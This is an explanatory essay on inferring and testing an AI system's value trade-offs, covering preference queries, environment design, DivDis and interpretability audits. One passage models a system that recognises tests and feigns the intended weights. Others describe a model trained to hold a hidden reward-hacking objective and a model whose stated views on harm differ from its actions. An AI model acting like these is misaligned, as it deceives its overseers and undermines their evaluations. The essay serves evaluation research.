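*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules on simulated users in four environments. Information gain learned the users' weights significantly faster. Users also gave fewer wrong answers under it, especially early on, because its questions were easier. Letting users answer "About Equal" helped the older rule a lot, but information gain still did better.

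APReL also includes a rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that chooses questions by regret. The rule suits a designer who cares more about finding the best behaviour than about finding the exact weights, since it ignores differences that would hardly affect the result. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a later method that generates several questions at once. This saves computing time and lets several people answer in parallel, but it may take more questions in total because the program can't adapt each question to the previous answer.

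### Choosing the environment

A designer who controls a system's surroundings can answer the same questions by observing its behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple construction for an agent whose reward in each state is an unknown number between −1 and 1. In every state, the agent can stay for ever or move to a reference state where the reward is zero. The designer adds a known bonus or penalty to the unknown reward. If the agent stays, the total is at least zero, and if it leaves, the total is at most zero. She then adjusts the bonus or penalty and repeats the experiment, each time halving the range of possible values for the unknown reward.

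The same experiment can run in all states at once, so seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Amin and Singh showed earlier that a designer could do this by changing only where actions lead, without adding bonuses. If the designer has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

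Designers usually have much less control. In another version, the tasks arrive in any order, and a person corrects the agent only when its choice loses more than some tolerance ε. The agent acts on the weighting at the centre of an ellipsoid containing all those still possible. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, so a smaller one can enclose what is left. With *d* weights between −1 and 1, suitably scaled attributes and perfect corrections, the number of costly mistakes is at most

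2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε).

For three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 101 mistakes. It holds even for tasks chosen to cause mistakes, so an ordinary sequence might cause far fewer. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the weights. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can copy the first correction and learn nothing more.

In some environments, choices cannot reveal part of the weighting at all. If fuel and time added up to the same amount on every route, for example, raising both weights equally would never change which route was chosen. The paper proves that the accuracy of the recovered weights depends on how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least. Before collecting choices, a designer could check the options for directions in which they hardly vary.

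Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used fixed data and suggested active learning for future work. In Roadworld, active learning would mean adding roads like the detour that saves fuel but takes longer.

### Models trained to disagree

These methods need a list of attributes. For images and text, a designer may not know which features a model could be using, but she can train several models to use different ones. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, an example like the earlier one of birds and cars. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert shows whether a classifier should look at the animal or the background.

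Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training examples correctly. The designer also supplies new examples without labels, and training minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on them, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. Someone then labels the new examples on which the heads differ most, and the designer keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

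In one experiment, every training photograph showed either a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. The test included all four combinations of bird and background.

| Method, with two heads or models | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, with the better one chosen using new labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

A designer can use a discriminating case to pick the right weighting only if that weighting is already among her candidates. Labelling informative cases hardly helped when the two networks had been trained in the usual way, presumably because both relied on the background. With DivDis, four labels were enough to beat two other methods that used 128.

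DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital outside its training data, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested. Its results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A rival method reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group when tuned using that group's scores, compared with 55.0% for DivDis. When tuned only on average accuracy, the rival fell to 40.6% on that group, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

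The method depends on the unlabelled examples. If all the new photographs also showed cows on grass and camels on sand, heads that used different features would still give the same answers, and the penalty might push them towards arbitrary errors. Lee and colleagues mostly used two heads, which may be too few. Teney and colleagues built a test in which four separate features each predicted the label, and pointed out that two models could not cover them all. Their method compares which small changes to an image affect each model's answer, and trains the models to respond to different changes. It also discourages the models from relying on changes that don't occur in natural images, since models that differ only in their response to odd patterns of pixels could behave identically in use.

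Zhang, Sleight and colleagues applied a similar idea to finished systems by looking for requests on which twelve language models disagreed. Developers rarely train a large language model several times to produce versions that disagree, so comparing existing models is a cheaper substitute. But the comparison will not find a fault that every existing model shares.

### Where these tests fail

A test may strongly favour the intended weighting over its rival even if the system has neither. Suppose the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which make one unit of the first attribute worth nine of the second. The system will refuse two units of the second for one of the first, as would a system with the intended weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Nine such comparisons could produce odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the intended weighting, even though it is wrong. The designer can guard against this by also including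 an offer above the intended rate of three units for one. A system with the intended weights would accept five units for one, but a system with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would refuse.

Offers on both sides don't help with an attribute that nobody has listed. If the designer keeps every answer the same length, she will never learn that the system rewards length. She should therefore include some random cases, which may reveal something she didn't think to look for. If 59 random cases produce no unexplained choice, she can be 95% confident that the rate of such choices is below 5% in cases of that kind, although a rare disaster would still be possible.

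Some discriminating cases are too expensive or dangerous to create, such as letting a system attack real hospitals to find out how much weight it gives to patients' welfare. A weighted sum predicts the same choice between one unit of one value and two of another as between a thousand and two thousand, so a designer could test the trade with small stakes. That would mislead her if the system values extra units less and less, or follows a firm rule only when the stakes are high. She could also describe the case to the system or simulate it, but Mythos 5 showed how far a model's answers about harm can differ from what it does while completing a task.

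In other cases, people don't agree on the right answer, so the designer can't calculate a single regret. She could report the rate at which the system trades one value for another and calculate the regret separately for each group's preferred weights. A system that loses little by any group's weights might then be acceptable to all of them, as Denver's new bullet was. If every option loses a lot by some group's weights, a better test won't settle whose weights should count.

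Discriminating tests are unusual by design, which may make them easier for a model to recognise. Suppose a system has the rival weights but acts as if it had the intended ones whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the comparisons and its answers are 70% reliable, 62% of its answers will fit the intended weights. After about 14 comparisons, the tester will on average wrongly favour the intended weighting by 19 to 1, and more comparisons will make her more confident. If the system recognises exactly half of the comparisons, its answers will favour neither weighting. Hiding the comparisons inside ordinary tasks could help, but it would then be harder to hold everything else equal.

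### What a model's internals can add

Looking inside a model may reveal a rival that its behaviour has not yet exposed. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues joined each picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a network's internal calculations to highlight the parts of an image that influenced its answer, showed that one of the network's two heads was using the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was to recognise vehicles could then choose the right head from a single training image, without needing a new case on which the heads disagreed.

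Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a harder version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other biases that it had only read about. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rated highly, and not just the specific behaviours it had been trained on.

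Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

That team had no access to the model's internals or its training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The hidden objective was also unusually easy to describe, and the training documents discussed it at length. If a model gave slightly too much weight to pleasing the user, its training data might contain no such discussion.

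Even a successful audit of this kind identifies what a model responds to, but not how much of one value it will give up for another. If auditors find a feature for flattery, they still need trades between flattery and accuracy to measure its weight. The audit is most useful at the start of the procedure, because it can add to the list a rival that the designer would not have thought of. In some models, researchers can also strengthen or weaken the feature and repeat the trades. If the model's choices change as predicted, this is better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects the model's priorities.
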